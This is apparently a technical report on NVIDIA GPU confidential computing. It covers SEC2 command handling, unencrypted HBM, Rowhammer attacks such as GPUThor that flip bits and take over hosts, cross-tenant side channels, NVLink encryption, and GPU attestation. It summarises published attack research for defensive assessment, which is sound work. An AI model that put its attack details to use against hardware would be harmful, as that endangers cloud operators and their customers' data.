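1. The driver sends signed commands to SEC2, which verifies them and sets up 16 pairs of channels inside the protected region. One channel in each pair launches work and the other tracks its progress.
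2. For each later task, the driver encrypts the commands and leaves them in shared memory. A launch channel decrypts them into the protected region and starts them on a copy engine. The completion signals return encrypted.

The second stage is well protected, but in the first stage SEC2's own queue, pointer and semaphores remain in shared memory, unencrypted and unsigned. A malicious host could change them to direct SEC2 to a different set of commands. It could not simply insert new commands, because SEC2 should reject any that lack a valid signature.

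Gu and colleagues changed their view of how serious this is. In July 2025, they wrote that tampering with the queue would amount to denial of service, which is out of scope. The 2026 version says that it exposes information and could partly undermine the integrity of execution. Neither version reports an attack that made SEC2 do anything harmful, so the change seems to reflect a stricter judgment of the same evidence.

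**Memory erasure.** When the driver frees GPU memory, SEC2 overwrites it with zeros. The driver divides a large area into pieces and signs the erase command for each one. SEC2 checks the signature before it erases the piece. The host can't alter these commands, but it can read them and so learn when the VM frees memory and how much.

SEC2 also reports its progress through semaphores in shared memory, which it can't protect because it can't encrypt. A host could change a semaphore so that the driver treats an area as clean before SEC2 has erased it. The damage would probably stay within the same VM, since the GPU wipes its memory before another customer gets it. A driver update alone may not fix this on the H100, because the limitation is in SEC2 itself.

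The erasure commands would be easier to hide. Older drivers signed them with a key they also used for other work. Newer drivers have two keys just for erasure, one for signing and one for encryption, but the version Gu and colleagues studied did not use the encryption key. They suggest that NVIDIA may plan to use it later.

**CUDA.** This path carries the customer's data and programs, so it matters most, and it is also the one that the group could assess least. CUDA handles most of its work without going through the open-source drivers. Gu and colleagues saw it obtain keys for SEC2 and the copy engines, but could not follow how it used them for every kind of data. They list five kinds that need protection:

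- the customer's data, such as weights and prompts
- the code of GPU programs
- the values passed to each program
- the settings for each launch
- the command queues

Large transfers probably go through the copy engines, as in the tensor example, and work by Tan and colleagues supports this. They could only speculate about the smaller items, suggesting that CUDA encrypts the launch settings and that SEC2 fetches and checks them before a program starts.

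Asad and Grunseid give a different account for Blackwell, in which each program launch goes through the encrypted command channel to the GSP. Their evidence is that launches take longer in confidential mode and that tracing showed calls from the host to the GSP. But CUDA on the H100 obtained no GSP keys, so if their account is right, either CUDA sends launches through the kernel driver or the two generations work differently. They measured speed and did not test security, so their results don't show whether every part of a launch is encrypted.

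### What the findings mean for a customer

None of the confirmed leaks exposed prompts, model weights or keys. In their slides, Gu and colleagues conclude that the design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". For many customers, that context will add little to what a host can already learn from the size and timing of encrypted transfers. The unprotected queue fields are a bigger concern because the host can both read and change them, and a flaw elsewhere in the firmware might let it exploit such a change.

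The group reported its findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publication. The paper does not include a response from NVIDIA, and the company does not appear to have published one, so it is unclear whether NVIDIA accepts the findings or has fixed any of them.

The study also covers only a small part of what customers now use. The group tested one H100 at a time, with AMD processors and driver versions 550 and 570. They could not test several GPUs together because their system did not support that in confidential mode. They inferred much of what happens inside the engines from messages and patents, and patents may describe features that NVIDIA never built or later changed.

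NVIDIA has since released Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* page advertises protection that spans 72 GPUs of the next generation, Rubin. The Blackwell measurements show that the bounce buffers and the encryption on the processor carried over from Hopper, but not whether the exposed queue fields and semaphores did. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the memory inspection on the newer GPUs, or NVIDIA would have to publish the details.

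## Is data safe inside the accelerator's own memory?

In confidential mode, a GPU decrypts weights and prompts as they arrive and holds them as plaintext in the compute protected region. It could protect them there in three ways:

- **Blocking access:** the GPU refuses the host's requests to read or write the region.
- **Encrypting the contents:** someone who gets around the block, for example by probing the memory chips, finds only ciphertext.
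- **Detecting changes:** the GPU stores an authentication tag with each block of data and checks it on every read.

Encryption alone does not detect changes. If a bit of the ciphertext flips, the GPU still decrypts the data and then computes with the wrong value.

### What Hopper and Blackwell provide

NVIDIA's large data-center GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU's processor. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a smaller server card, has its memory chips outside the package.

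| Protection | H100 | B200 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the host's access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encrypts memory contents | No | Unsettled | Yes |
| Detects deliberate changes | None documented | None documented | None documented |

The B200 entry is unsettled because published accounts conflict. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the H100's HBM is unencrypted and that the B100, another Blackwell GPU, adds HBM encryption. They are right about the H100, whose HBM NVIDIA leaves unencrypted because it believes common physical tools, such as interposers, cannot get at memory inside the package. They did not test the B100 claim because they could not rent a B100 in confidential mode. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CLOAKLM*, write that both generations control access to HBM but do not encrypt it.

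NVIDIA's documents do not resolve the conflict. Its August 2025 release notes list encryption of traffic to external memory for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, but not for the B200. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises encrypted NVLink on the B200 and B300 but doesn't mention encrypted HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur refer to keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", but they are describing Hopper as well as Blackwell, so the phrase can't be evidence of HBM encryption.

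The B200's HBM is probably unencrypted, since NVIDIA would have good reason to advertise memory encryption if the chip had it. A customer who needs encrypted memory should get a written answer from NVIDIA.

### Is memory inside the package too hard to probe?

According to NVIDIA, an H100 combines the processor and 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in a single package. Main memory modules and PCIe cards plug into sockets, where an attacker can insert an interposer, but the wires between the H100's processor and its HBM have no such connector. An attacker would have to open the package and reach those wires without breaking the GPU, which would then have to pass attestation before the customer released any keys.

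NVIDIA's choices are consistent with this argument. It encrypts memory on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, where the memory wires run outside the package, but not on the H100, where they stay inside it. Jain and colleagues argue that hardware probing could still recover weights from HBM in confidential mode, but they do not demonstrate it.

This argument depends on the cost of an attack, though, and attackers will spend more on some targets than on others. A prompt passes through the GPU in seconds, but a model's weights stay in memory for as long as the service runs, often on many GPUs. A thief needs to steal them only once and could afford to ruin several GPUs in the attempt. Chrapek and colleagues put the price of one H100 at about $30,000, while training a model can cost tens of millions of dollars. Attestation may not help either, because a physically modified GPU can still hold a valid signing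 key. The package therefore protects prompts better than the weights of a very valuable model.

NVIDIA aims to protect against interposers on PCIe and main memory but puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

Packaging also doesn't stop attacks that need no physical probe. If a firmware flaw lets an attacker past the access controls, nothing else protects the data in unencrypted memory. Jain and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to its overhead, since a language model reads its weights from memory for every token it generates. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell encrypts its memory and is still a useful product, but HBM is faster than that card's memory, and encrypting it at full speed would take more hardware.

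### How repeated access can flip bits

Rowhammer is a way to change memory without writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. To read any cell, the chip has to open its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. The charge also leaks away over time, so the chip refreshes every row at least every 32 milliseconds or so. If a program opens a row often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighboring row can flip. This can happen even if the program has no permission to access the neighboring row, which may hold someone else's data.

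Chip makers have added a defense that tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early. It can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers defeat it by accessing many decoy rows.

Researchers have studied Rowhammer in main memory for over a decade, but *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card. GPU memory is slow to answer each request, so a single thread could open rows only about 100,000 times per refresh period, too few to flip a bit. Using many threads at once brought this close to the maximum of about 500,000. The paper reports eight bit flips in the four memory banks tested on an NVIDIA A6000, whose GDDR6 memory sits outside the GPU package. It reports none on an A100, which has HBM, or on an RTX 3080.

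Eight flips were enough for the group to reduce the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%, using a single flip each time. Each flip changed the highest bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format these models used, turning that bit on multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,554 and far outweighs the other values in the calculation.

Three attacks in 2026 went further and corrupted the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how an attacker can then read and write any data on the GPU or take control of the whole system. The other two, GeForge and GDDRHammer, gave the attacker control of the host when the IOMMU was off.

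All of these attacks produced few bit flips because they hammered decoy rows as much as the rows next to the target. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) worked out how the GPU merges repeated requests and how often the memory's defense acts, so they could concentrate on the rows next to the target. The table gives the results with error correction turned off.

| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
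|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |
| GPUThor | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | A4000 | 72,768 |

On the A6000, the increase cut the time needed to find a usable flip and take control from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method to 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

### Why error correction did not stop it

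NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer has been to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). On these cards, ECC appears to store one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error in a different bit. ECC then flips that bit too, and the GPU continues with corrupted data.

ECC could stop the earlier attacks, but not GPUThor. Lin and colleagues turned ECC on for the A6000 and attacked four memory banks. They caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it corrected wrongly without raising an alarm. They could not repeat the test on the A5000, the most vulnerable card, because the cloud company they rented it from did not let them turn ECC on.

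A detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The group caused about one such error an hour and estimates that a cloud server would lose around 5.5 hours of working time a day at that rate. After nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card reported a fault that qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

Detected errors can also give an attacker control, because GPU programs keep running for about ten milliseconds after the error. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in places an attacker could use, and the researchers took over the host within that time, but only with the IOMMU off. The one silent error allowed a more powerful attack that worked even with the IOMMU on. Finding suitable bits without triggering alarms took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

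An administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the A6000's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Stronger codes would help, but they would use more memory and slow programs further. ECC on these cards already uses 6.25% of memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues also recommend counting how often each row is opened, or checking the integrity of memory contents. An integrity check would be the most direct remedy, because a forged or damaged block would fail it no matter how many bits had changed.

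### Does Rowhammer threaten a confidential GPU?

Nobody has shown that these attacks work against a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode. Every card on which they flipped bits belongs to the Ampere generation, which predates that mode. Lin and colleagues also tried GPUThor on cards with HBM, cards with GDDR6X, and newer cards with GDDR6, and found no flips.

That is reassuring but does not prove that HBM is immune. *GPUHammer* notes that tests with special equipment flipped bits in HBM2, an older version, after about 20,000 activations of a row. The GPUs that resisted may have better defenses that nobody has yet reverse-engineered, as was true of GDDR6 until 2025. *GPUBreach* reports that NVIDIA's security notice suggests Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

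The way customers use confidential GPUs gives stronger protection. All of these attacks start with a program running on the GPU. When one confidential VM has the whole GPU, neither the host nor another customer can start a program there. The attacker would have to be inside the VM already, perhaps through a malicious software package or a service that lets its users run their own GPU code.

Even then, a GPU that exchanges data through a bounce buffer can access only the VM's shared pages, so an attack that uses the GPU to overwrite the VM's private memory directly should fail. TDISP would remove this restriction.

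The host can still access the small unprotected part of GPU memory, which is presumably on the same chips as the protected region. None of these papers tested whether the host could flip bits in the protected region by accessing the unprotected part over PCIe. The host would probably have difficulty opening rows fast enough, but this would be worth testing on an H100.

### What tenants on a shared GPU can learn about each other

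A side channel reveals information through something other than the data itself, such as timing. Cloud companies often divide a GPU among customers, and NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature does this in hardware by giving each customer a separate partition. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found two side channels that cross these partitions on the GH200, which joins a Hopper GPU to an Arm processor.

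The GH200's GPU can read main memory directly, but its own memory is faster, so hardware counters track how often the GPU uses each area of main memory. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the data to GPU memory. All partitions share one pool of 256 counters. If one customer's program uses many areas of memory, it can push out another customer's counter, which then restarts from zero. The second customer notices because its data moves later than expected.

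The second side channel comes from the driver, which handles every customer's moves in one queue. A spy can measure how long its own moves take and infer what the other customers are doing.

The researchers first tested the channels with two programs that were secretly cooperating:

| Method | Bits per second | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counters | 8,500 | 1.5% |
| Shared counters, two sets | 15,500 | About 5% |
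| Driver delays | 8,100 | 4% |

At 8,500 bits per second, leaking a 140 GB model would take more than four years, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 0.03 seconds. The sender would need a program in the victim's partition that could already read the key.

Spying on an unsuspecting victim gave less detailed information. With the shared counters, the researchers could tell ten GPU programs apart with 94% accuracy. With the driver delays, they identified which language model was running with around 90% accuracy or more and estimated the length of its prompt to within 4.6 tokens on average, but they did not recover the text of any prompt. They could also recognize programs that ran only on the processor, because these delayed the driver too.

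NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leaks are coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink, which seems right because the leaks come from the counters and the driver. NVIDIA's point about coarseness is fairer, though a prompt's length can be sensitive if it helps identify a known document.

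These results do not apply directly to a GPU that one confidential VM has to itself. The researchers' victim and spy ran in separate containers (isolated groups of programs that share an operating system) and used the same driver. In NVIDIA's confidential modes, each VM has its own driver, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state that VMs do not share GPUs. Chrapek and colleagues add that confidential mode excluded MIG as of 2025. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes also rule out the Multi-Process Service, another way for programs to share a GPU.

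To get this safety, even a customer with a small model must rent an entire GPU. If NVIDIA later allows confidential VMs to share a GPU, it will have to deal with the shared counters. The problem could also arise inside a single confidential VM that runs containers for customers who do not trust each other.

### What a job leaves behind

Freeing memory does not by itself erase it. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered rendered images and AI model outputs from GPU memory that other programs had finished using.

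Confidential mode tries to prevent this by scrubbing, or overwriting, old data. The GPU will not set up keys with a new VM's driver until a reset has wiped the GPU's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a cleanup of the GPU's state before a VM closes and say that closing the VM destroys the keys. A host that had recorded the encrypted traffic could not then get the keys from the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur give no test results for the cleanup, so customers have to trust the firmware that performs it.

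Old information can also remain outside the main memory. On the GH200, Nazaraliyev and colleagues ran a program that accessed an area of memory 128 times and then ended. When they ran it again, the counter for those accesses continued from 128 if another program had kept the GPU busy in between, and started from zero only if the GPU had been idle. A thorough reset must therefore clear counters, caches and registers as well as memory.

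Scrubbing memory between VMs does not separate the users of a single service. PyTorch, which many AI services use to manage GPU memory, keeps memory after use so that it can reuse it quickly. Jain and colleagues note that the same physical pages may serve different requests or different users. A bug in the service could therefore expose one user's data to another even if the GPU's protection works correctly. The service's own code has to prevent this, and attestation can show only which code is running.

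### Can software hide the weights?

Without memory encryption, software can at least make stolen data harder to use. CloakLM, the system that Jain and colleagues built, rearranges a model's weights so that a copy of the GPU's memory looks like a book with its pages shuffled. It works in three ways:

- It loads the model's layers in random order.
- It scatters each layer across random 2 MB pages of memory and reshuffles them from time to time.
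- It sends dummy traffic over PCIe to slow down anyone copying the memory.

The GPU's page tables keep track of where everything is, so the model runs as before.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S cards. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, it reduced the share of memory in which neighboring addresses were also physical neighbors from 91% to 2%. They then copied the GPU's memory and tried to put the pages back in order, checking each attempt against a known correct answer from the model. Without CloakLM, they rebuilt 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in that time, because the 32 pages it fills can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

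But a real attacker would not have to try every order. Each page still contains 2 MB of plaintext weights, and pages from the same layer may have similar statistics. If the model was adapted from a public one, the attacker could match each page to the original. Jain and colleagues did not report testing such methods, so the eight-hour result shows only that the simplest attack fails.

The CloakLM paper also describes the slowdown as negligible when the system reshuffles the pages once every 1,000 inference steps, but it reports that a shuffle takes 1.6 to 3 seconds. If a step takes 20 milliseconds, 1,000 steps take 20 seconds, and a 1.6-second pause would add 8%. The slowdown would be negligible only if later shuffles were much faster than the first or the steps were much longer.

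CloakLM also trusts the host's operating system and hypervisor, while confidential computing does not. A hostile host could read the page tables on an ordinary GPU and undo the shuffling. Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy" and suggest using CloakLM alongside confidential mode, where it might slow down someone who had probed the HBM. They have not tested that combination, and the L40S has no confidential mode. CloakLM rearranges only the weights, so it would not hide prompts from that attacker.

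## What protects traffic between GPUs and out to networks and storage?

The 140 GB model from the earlier examples does not fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory, so at least two GPUs have to share it. In a common arrangement called tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer's weights and multiplies the same input by its slice. The GPUs must then add up their partial results, in an exchange called an all-reduce, before the next layer can start.

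Suppose the model has 80 layers with two all-reduces each, and represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 8,192 two-byte numbers. Each GPU must then share about 2.6 MB of partial results per token, or 26 GB for a 10,000-token prompt. The GPUs calculate these intermediate values, called activations, from the prompt, so an attacker who captured them and also had the weights could probably reconstruct the prompt.

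Training adds more traffic. GPUs that have processed different data must average their gradients, which contain one correction for each weight. Large jobs run on many servers, so gradients also cross a network. A training job also regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state from which it can restart. In a common training setup, a checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight, or close to a terabyte for this model.

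Inside a server, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU link, usually through chips called NVSwitches. NVLink is separate from PCIe, so IDE does not protect it. Hopper's single-GPU confidential mode avoids the problem by blocking other GPUs from the compute protected region, but it limits the customer to models that fit on one GPU.

### Protected PCIe: eight Hopper GPUs with plaintext between them

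For larger models on Hopper, NVIDIA offers Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one confidential VM. Traffic between the VM and the GPUs still passes encrypted through a bounce buffer, but traffic between the GPUs crosses NVLink in plaintext.

NVIDIA explains in its documentation for the mode that it chose to trust NVLink because encrypting transfers would add delay and restrict how programs can move data. On Hopper, the copy engines do the encryption, so a protected NVLink transfer would need one copy engine to encrypt the data and another to decrypt it at the other end. When NVIDIA announced the mode's general release, it listed the removal of NVLink encryption as a way to improve performance.

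The switches handle plaintext in this mode, so they are part of the trusted computing base, and attestation covers both their configuration and the GPUs'. Assigning the whole group to one VM keeps other customers off the switches, but a customer who needs only four GPUs must take eight.

Protected PCIe also weakens encryption key management on the PCIe side. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list key replacement as unsupported in this mode, so the only way to get new keys is to shut down the VM and start another. If a copy engine runs out of initialization vectors first, the application crashes. NVIDIA also warns that an attacker could collect ciphertext and try to break the key, and it leaves customers to judge how much data is safe to encrypt under one key.

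### What someone with physical access could do

A physical attack could expose NVLink data in Protected PCIe mode, according to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The reply lists three obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably harder to obtain than a PCIe analyzer. The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to attach this equipment. Attaching it might also disturb the signal enough to slow the link or corrupt data, which the customer might notice.

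These obstacles would probably stop a technician with an hour alone in the server room, but they are less likely to stop an operator who owns the server and can modify it before any customer arrives. No one seems to have publicly demonstrated an NVLink tap, but Hermes interpreted GPU commands on PCIe even though NVIDIA had never published their format.

The data a tap on NVLink would capture depends on the job. When a service uses tensor parallelism, the weights stay in place after loading, and mostly activations cross NVLink. Some training methods instead divide the weights among the GPUs, and each GPU fetches the missing parts of a layer just before using them. With these methods, a tap on all of one GPU's links could record the whole model.

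An attacker who could change NVLink traffic might alter the model's results. NVIDIA does not describe any authentication tags on NVLink in this mode, so the GPUs may be unable to detect a deliberate change.

When Nertney and Mandakolathur say that NVIDIA aims to protect against interposers, they do not mention NVLink. A customer whose threat model includes a hostile operator with physical access should not rely on Protected PCIe.

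### Blackwell's encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware in NVLink itself, so data no longer has to pass through the copy engines. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the encryption runs at or near the link's speed. It covers data that passes between GPUs, such as activations and gradients. One confidential VM can include up to eight GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption's overhead depends on how much of its time a job spends exchanging data between GPUs.

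Customers had to wait for software that supported the eight-GPU mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur described it in August 2025, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still limited a confidential VM to one B200. In the forum thread, a user assigned eight GPUs to a confidential VM, but NVLink did not appear, and the user was told that support was coming. A later post reported that eight B200s were working with the 590 driver.

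BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems* dates one cloud company's production deployment to March 3, 2026. The operations guide NVIDIA (2025) released in November covered only the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe, so encrypted NVLink probably became usable between November and March. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential container software list multi-GPU support for the B200 and, in a later version, the B300.

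Confidential mode disables switch multicast, in which a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers it to several other GPUs. Without multicast, a GPU sharing a result with seven others has to send it seven times or pass it along in stages. Programs that depend on multicast need another method. Asad and Grunseid give the example of a FlashInfer routine that combines an all-reduce with the next step of the calculation. FlashInfer is a library of GPU programs for language models.

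Encryption is at most part of the reason multicast is unsupported. If each pair of GPUs has its own key, a switch cannot copy one encrypted packet to seven receivers. But NVIDIA's operations guide also lists multicast as unsupported in Protected PCIe, where NVLink carries plaintext.

NVIDIA's public overviews do not explain how the GPUs agree on NVLink keys or whether the switches ever handle plaintext, so customers can't tell whether they still have to trust the switches. The evidence that the encryption works as described comes mainly from NVIDIA, because Asad and Grunseid measured only speed.

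The next generation, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected group from eight GPUs to 72. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* quotes an NVIDIA executive who called it the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment", covering the processors, the GPUs and NVLink. A model too large for eight GPUs could run on it without sending its activations over an outside network. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is now in production. It uses NVIDIA's own Vera processors, so the customer would depend on one company for both the processor's TEE and the GPU's.

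### Leaving the server

Traffic that leaves the server has less hardware protection. The table shows what is available in late 2026.

| Route | Confidential hardware design | Status | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network card to the VM's memory | TDISP | Microsoft has demonstrated it | Encrypt in the VM and use a bounce buffer |
| Network card directly to GPU memory | None in NVIDIA's guides | Unsupported in confidential mode as of November 2025 | Send the data through the VM |
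| Data processing unit | TDISP could admit one | Units with fast network encryption are available, but this does not keep the operator out | Encrypt before the data reaches the unit |
| Storage to the VM's memory | TDISP | As for network cards | Encrypt in the VM and check for old data |
| Cached context between machines | No separate design | Depends on the network card | Encrypt between two attested VMs |

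**Network cards.** In an ordinary AI cluster, a feature called GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory without stopping in main memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes describe it as incompatible with confidential mode. The GPU blocks PCIe requests to its protected region, and the network card is outside the trust boundary. To send gradients to a GPU in another server, a job has to use a longer route:

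1. The first GPU's copy engine encrypts the gradients and places them in a bounce buffer.
2. The VM decrypts them into its private memory.
3. The VM encrypts them again with a key it shares with the other server's VM, and Linux places the ciphertext in a second bounce buffer for the network card.
4. The network card sends the ciphertext, and the other server's card writes it to a bounce buffer there.
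5. The second VM decrypts the gradients and encrypts them for its own GPU.
6. The second GPU's copy engine decrypts them.

Each transfer needs three encryptions and three decryptions. The VMs can use an encrypted tunnel such as WireGuard for the network part, usually without changes to the training program. This keeps the data secret from the network and both hosts, but the encryption and decryption take processor time.

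TDISP would remove the bounce buffers between a VM and its network card. If the card also took over the network encryption, it would handle plaintext, and the customer would have to trust the card's firmware. NVIDIA's attestation documentation for network hardware lists SPDM in its glossary, which suggests that some of the company's network devices can already prove their identity. Direct transfers between the card and the GPU would also need a protected path between the two devices.

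**Cached context.** While a language model reads a prompt, it caches intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them for every word of the answer. Some services read prompts on one group of machines and write answers on another, so they must send this cache, which is as sensitive as the prompt, across the network.

The cache is also large. A model with the layout of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stores about 330 KB per token, or 3.3 GB for a 10,000-token prompt. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers between a B200 and its VM at about 10 GB per second. At that rate, passing the whole cache from one GPU to the VM would take a third of a second, not counting any network encryption, though eight GPUs could share the work. Asad and Grunseid describe this kind of transfer as harder in confidential mode but did not measure it.

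The two VMs should verify each other's attestation before they agree on a key. Otherwise the operator could set up an ordinary VM to receive the cache.

A **data processing unit (DPU)** is a network card with its own processor cores and software. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes how NVIDIA's BlueField-4 takes over networking, storage and security work from the main processor and gives the operator a single point of control. Tech Edition reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software can encrypt network traffic at up to 800 gigabits per second.

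This encryption protects against wiretaps and other customers. It protects against the operator only if the operator cannot obtain the keys or change the DPU's software, and neither article addresses whether the operator can do either. Until a confidential VM can verify the DPU and admit it through TDISP, the VM should treat the DPU as part of the untrusted network and encrypt all data before sending it there.

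**Storage.** Checkpoints leave the GPU by the same route as gradients, and the VM encrypts them before they reach the disk. The host can still see how large they are and how often the job saves them.

Encryption also does not stop the host from returning an old checkpoint. The old file would decrypt correctly, so the job would silently lose progress or restore a version of the model that the developer had since corrected. To detect this, the VM can record each checkpoint's fingerprint and step number somewhere the host cannot alter, such as a server the customer controls.

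### What traffic patterns reveal

As on PCIe, encrypting NVLink leaves the timing and volume of traffic visible. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Nazaraliyev et al., 2025) describes two ways for one program to observe another's use of NVLink. Its own transfers slow down when the other program is using the same link, and NVLink's performance counters reveal traffic. Two cooperating programs could send each other more than 70,000 bits per second this way, with an error rate of just under 5%. The researchers could also identify which of 18 applications was running, with an F1 score of up to 98%, and one of their attacks worked between separate VMs on Google Cloud.

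Encryption would not prevent this, because the attack never reads the data. NVIDIA's current multi-GPU modes avoid it by assigning all of a server's GPUs to one confidential VM, so there is no other customer who could carry out the attack. That rule will be expensive to keep in a 72-GPU system. If operators divide such a system among customers, they will need to limit access to the counters and keep customers from competing for the same links.

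Separating customers' NVLink traffic may not be enough, because their GPUs can still share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack between two GPUs with no NVLink. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own area of main memory and times each read. When the victim's GPU writes to main memory, the IOMMU must look up the address of each page. These lookups appear to slow the attacker's reads by competing with them at the memory controller, the circuit that serves main memory.

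The delay to the attacker's reads depends more on how many different pages the victim writes to than on how much data it writes. At 4 GB per second, a victim that wrote across a large area delayed the reads by about 80 nanoseconds, while one that kept reusing a small area did not. The delay disappeared when the researchers turned the IOMMU off.

| Goal | Best result | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Send a secret message between cooperating programs | 20 bits per second, with no errors in 512 bits | Errors of 1% to 2% in repeat tests |
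| Estimate the length of a model's answers | 0.99 correlation with the true length | 0.71 to 0.80 when the model chose where to stop |
| Detect whether a model refused a request | 96% balanced accuracy | Unreliable or impossible on two of the four models |
| Detect activity in vLLM with LMCache, a common serving setup | No better than chance | Tested in four configurations |

At 20 bits per second, a 256-bit key takes about 13 seconds to send, but a 140 GB model would take nearly 1,800 years. The attacks on language models revealed the length of answers but not their text. They worked from start to finish in six of nine trials on the three larger models, and they failed when requests came a second or less apart. The victims also kept part of the model in main memory, so they wrote to it continuously. With artificial traffic, Song and colleagues found no leak below an average of about 2 GB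 per second, but they could detect when a real model with 1.5 billion parameters was active even though it wrote less than 1 GB per second.

The experiments did not include GPUs in confidential mode. Transfers through a bounce buffer produced no usable signal, which is encouraging because confidential GPUs use bounce buffers today. TDISP could make the attack easier, since a GPU could then write directly to many different pages of a VM's memory.

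NVIDIA restricts some GPU timers in confidential mode to make timing attacks harder, but Asad and Grunseid could still use the GPU's global timer, and Song and colleagues relied on it for their attack. A hostile host has less need for timing attacks because it can already watch encrypted data arrive in the bounce buffer, so the main risk is from another customer on the same server.

Operators can reduce that risk by placing customers on different memory controllers. In one test, this cut the delay from 336 nanoseconds to 0.3. A victim can also hide its pattern by always writing across the same large area. With 256 MiB of padding, even an attacker who had adapted to the defense did no better than chance. Song and colleagues did not measure how much the padding would slow a real service.

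## How can a remote user check which GPU is doing the work?

Confidential mode does not help a customer whose prompts go to an ordinary GPU. The customer cannot see the server and does not trust the operator who chose its hardware, so the evidence has to come from the chips. An NVIDIA GPU signs a report about its identity and firmware, and the CPU signs a quote about the confidential VM. Even if both are genuine, the VM may be using a different GPU, or the customer's encrypted connection may end on a different machine.

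### From a fused key to NVIDIA's reference values

A program called the verifier checks the GPU, and it can run inside the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100 by intercepting functions in NVIDIA's attestation tools and driver.

Each GPU has a unique identity key, which NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses during manufacture. The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key. It derives this key at startup by combining a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so different firmware should produce a different key. Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA:

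| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU | Holds the public attestation key, signed with the identity key |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies this particular chip |
| Provisioner | The driver | Identifies the NVIDIA authority that signed the device's certificate |
| Model | The driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Serves as the starting point for trust |

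The check proceeds as follows:

1. The verifier collects the certificates and replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. Otherwise a compromised driver could supply a false root that made a false chain look valid.
2. It verifies the signatures up to the root and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report from the GPU and supplies a random number, which, as *EnclaveX* (2026) explains, the GPU includes in the report it signs.
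4. It verifies the report's signature. The report contains 64 records, each with a fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the firmware and driver versions.
5. It uses those versions to download NVIDIA's signed files of reference values, and checks the files against a second root certificate that it already holds.
6. It compares the measurements with the reference values. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

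If all the checks pass, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. Software in the VM makes that switch, so a remote customer who knows only that the GPU is running jobs cannot tell whether anyone did the checks.

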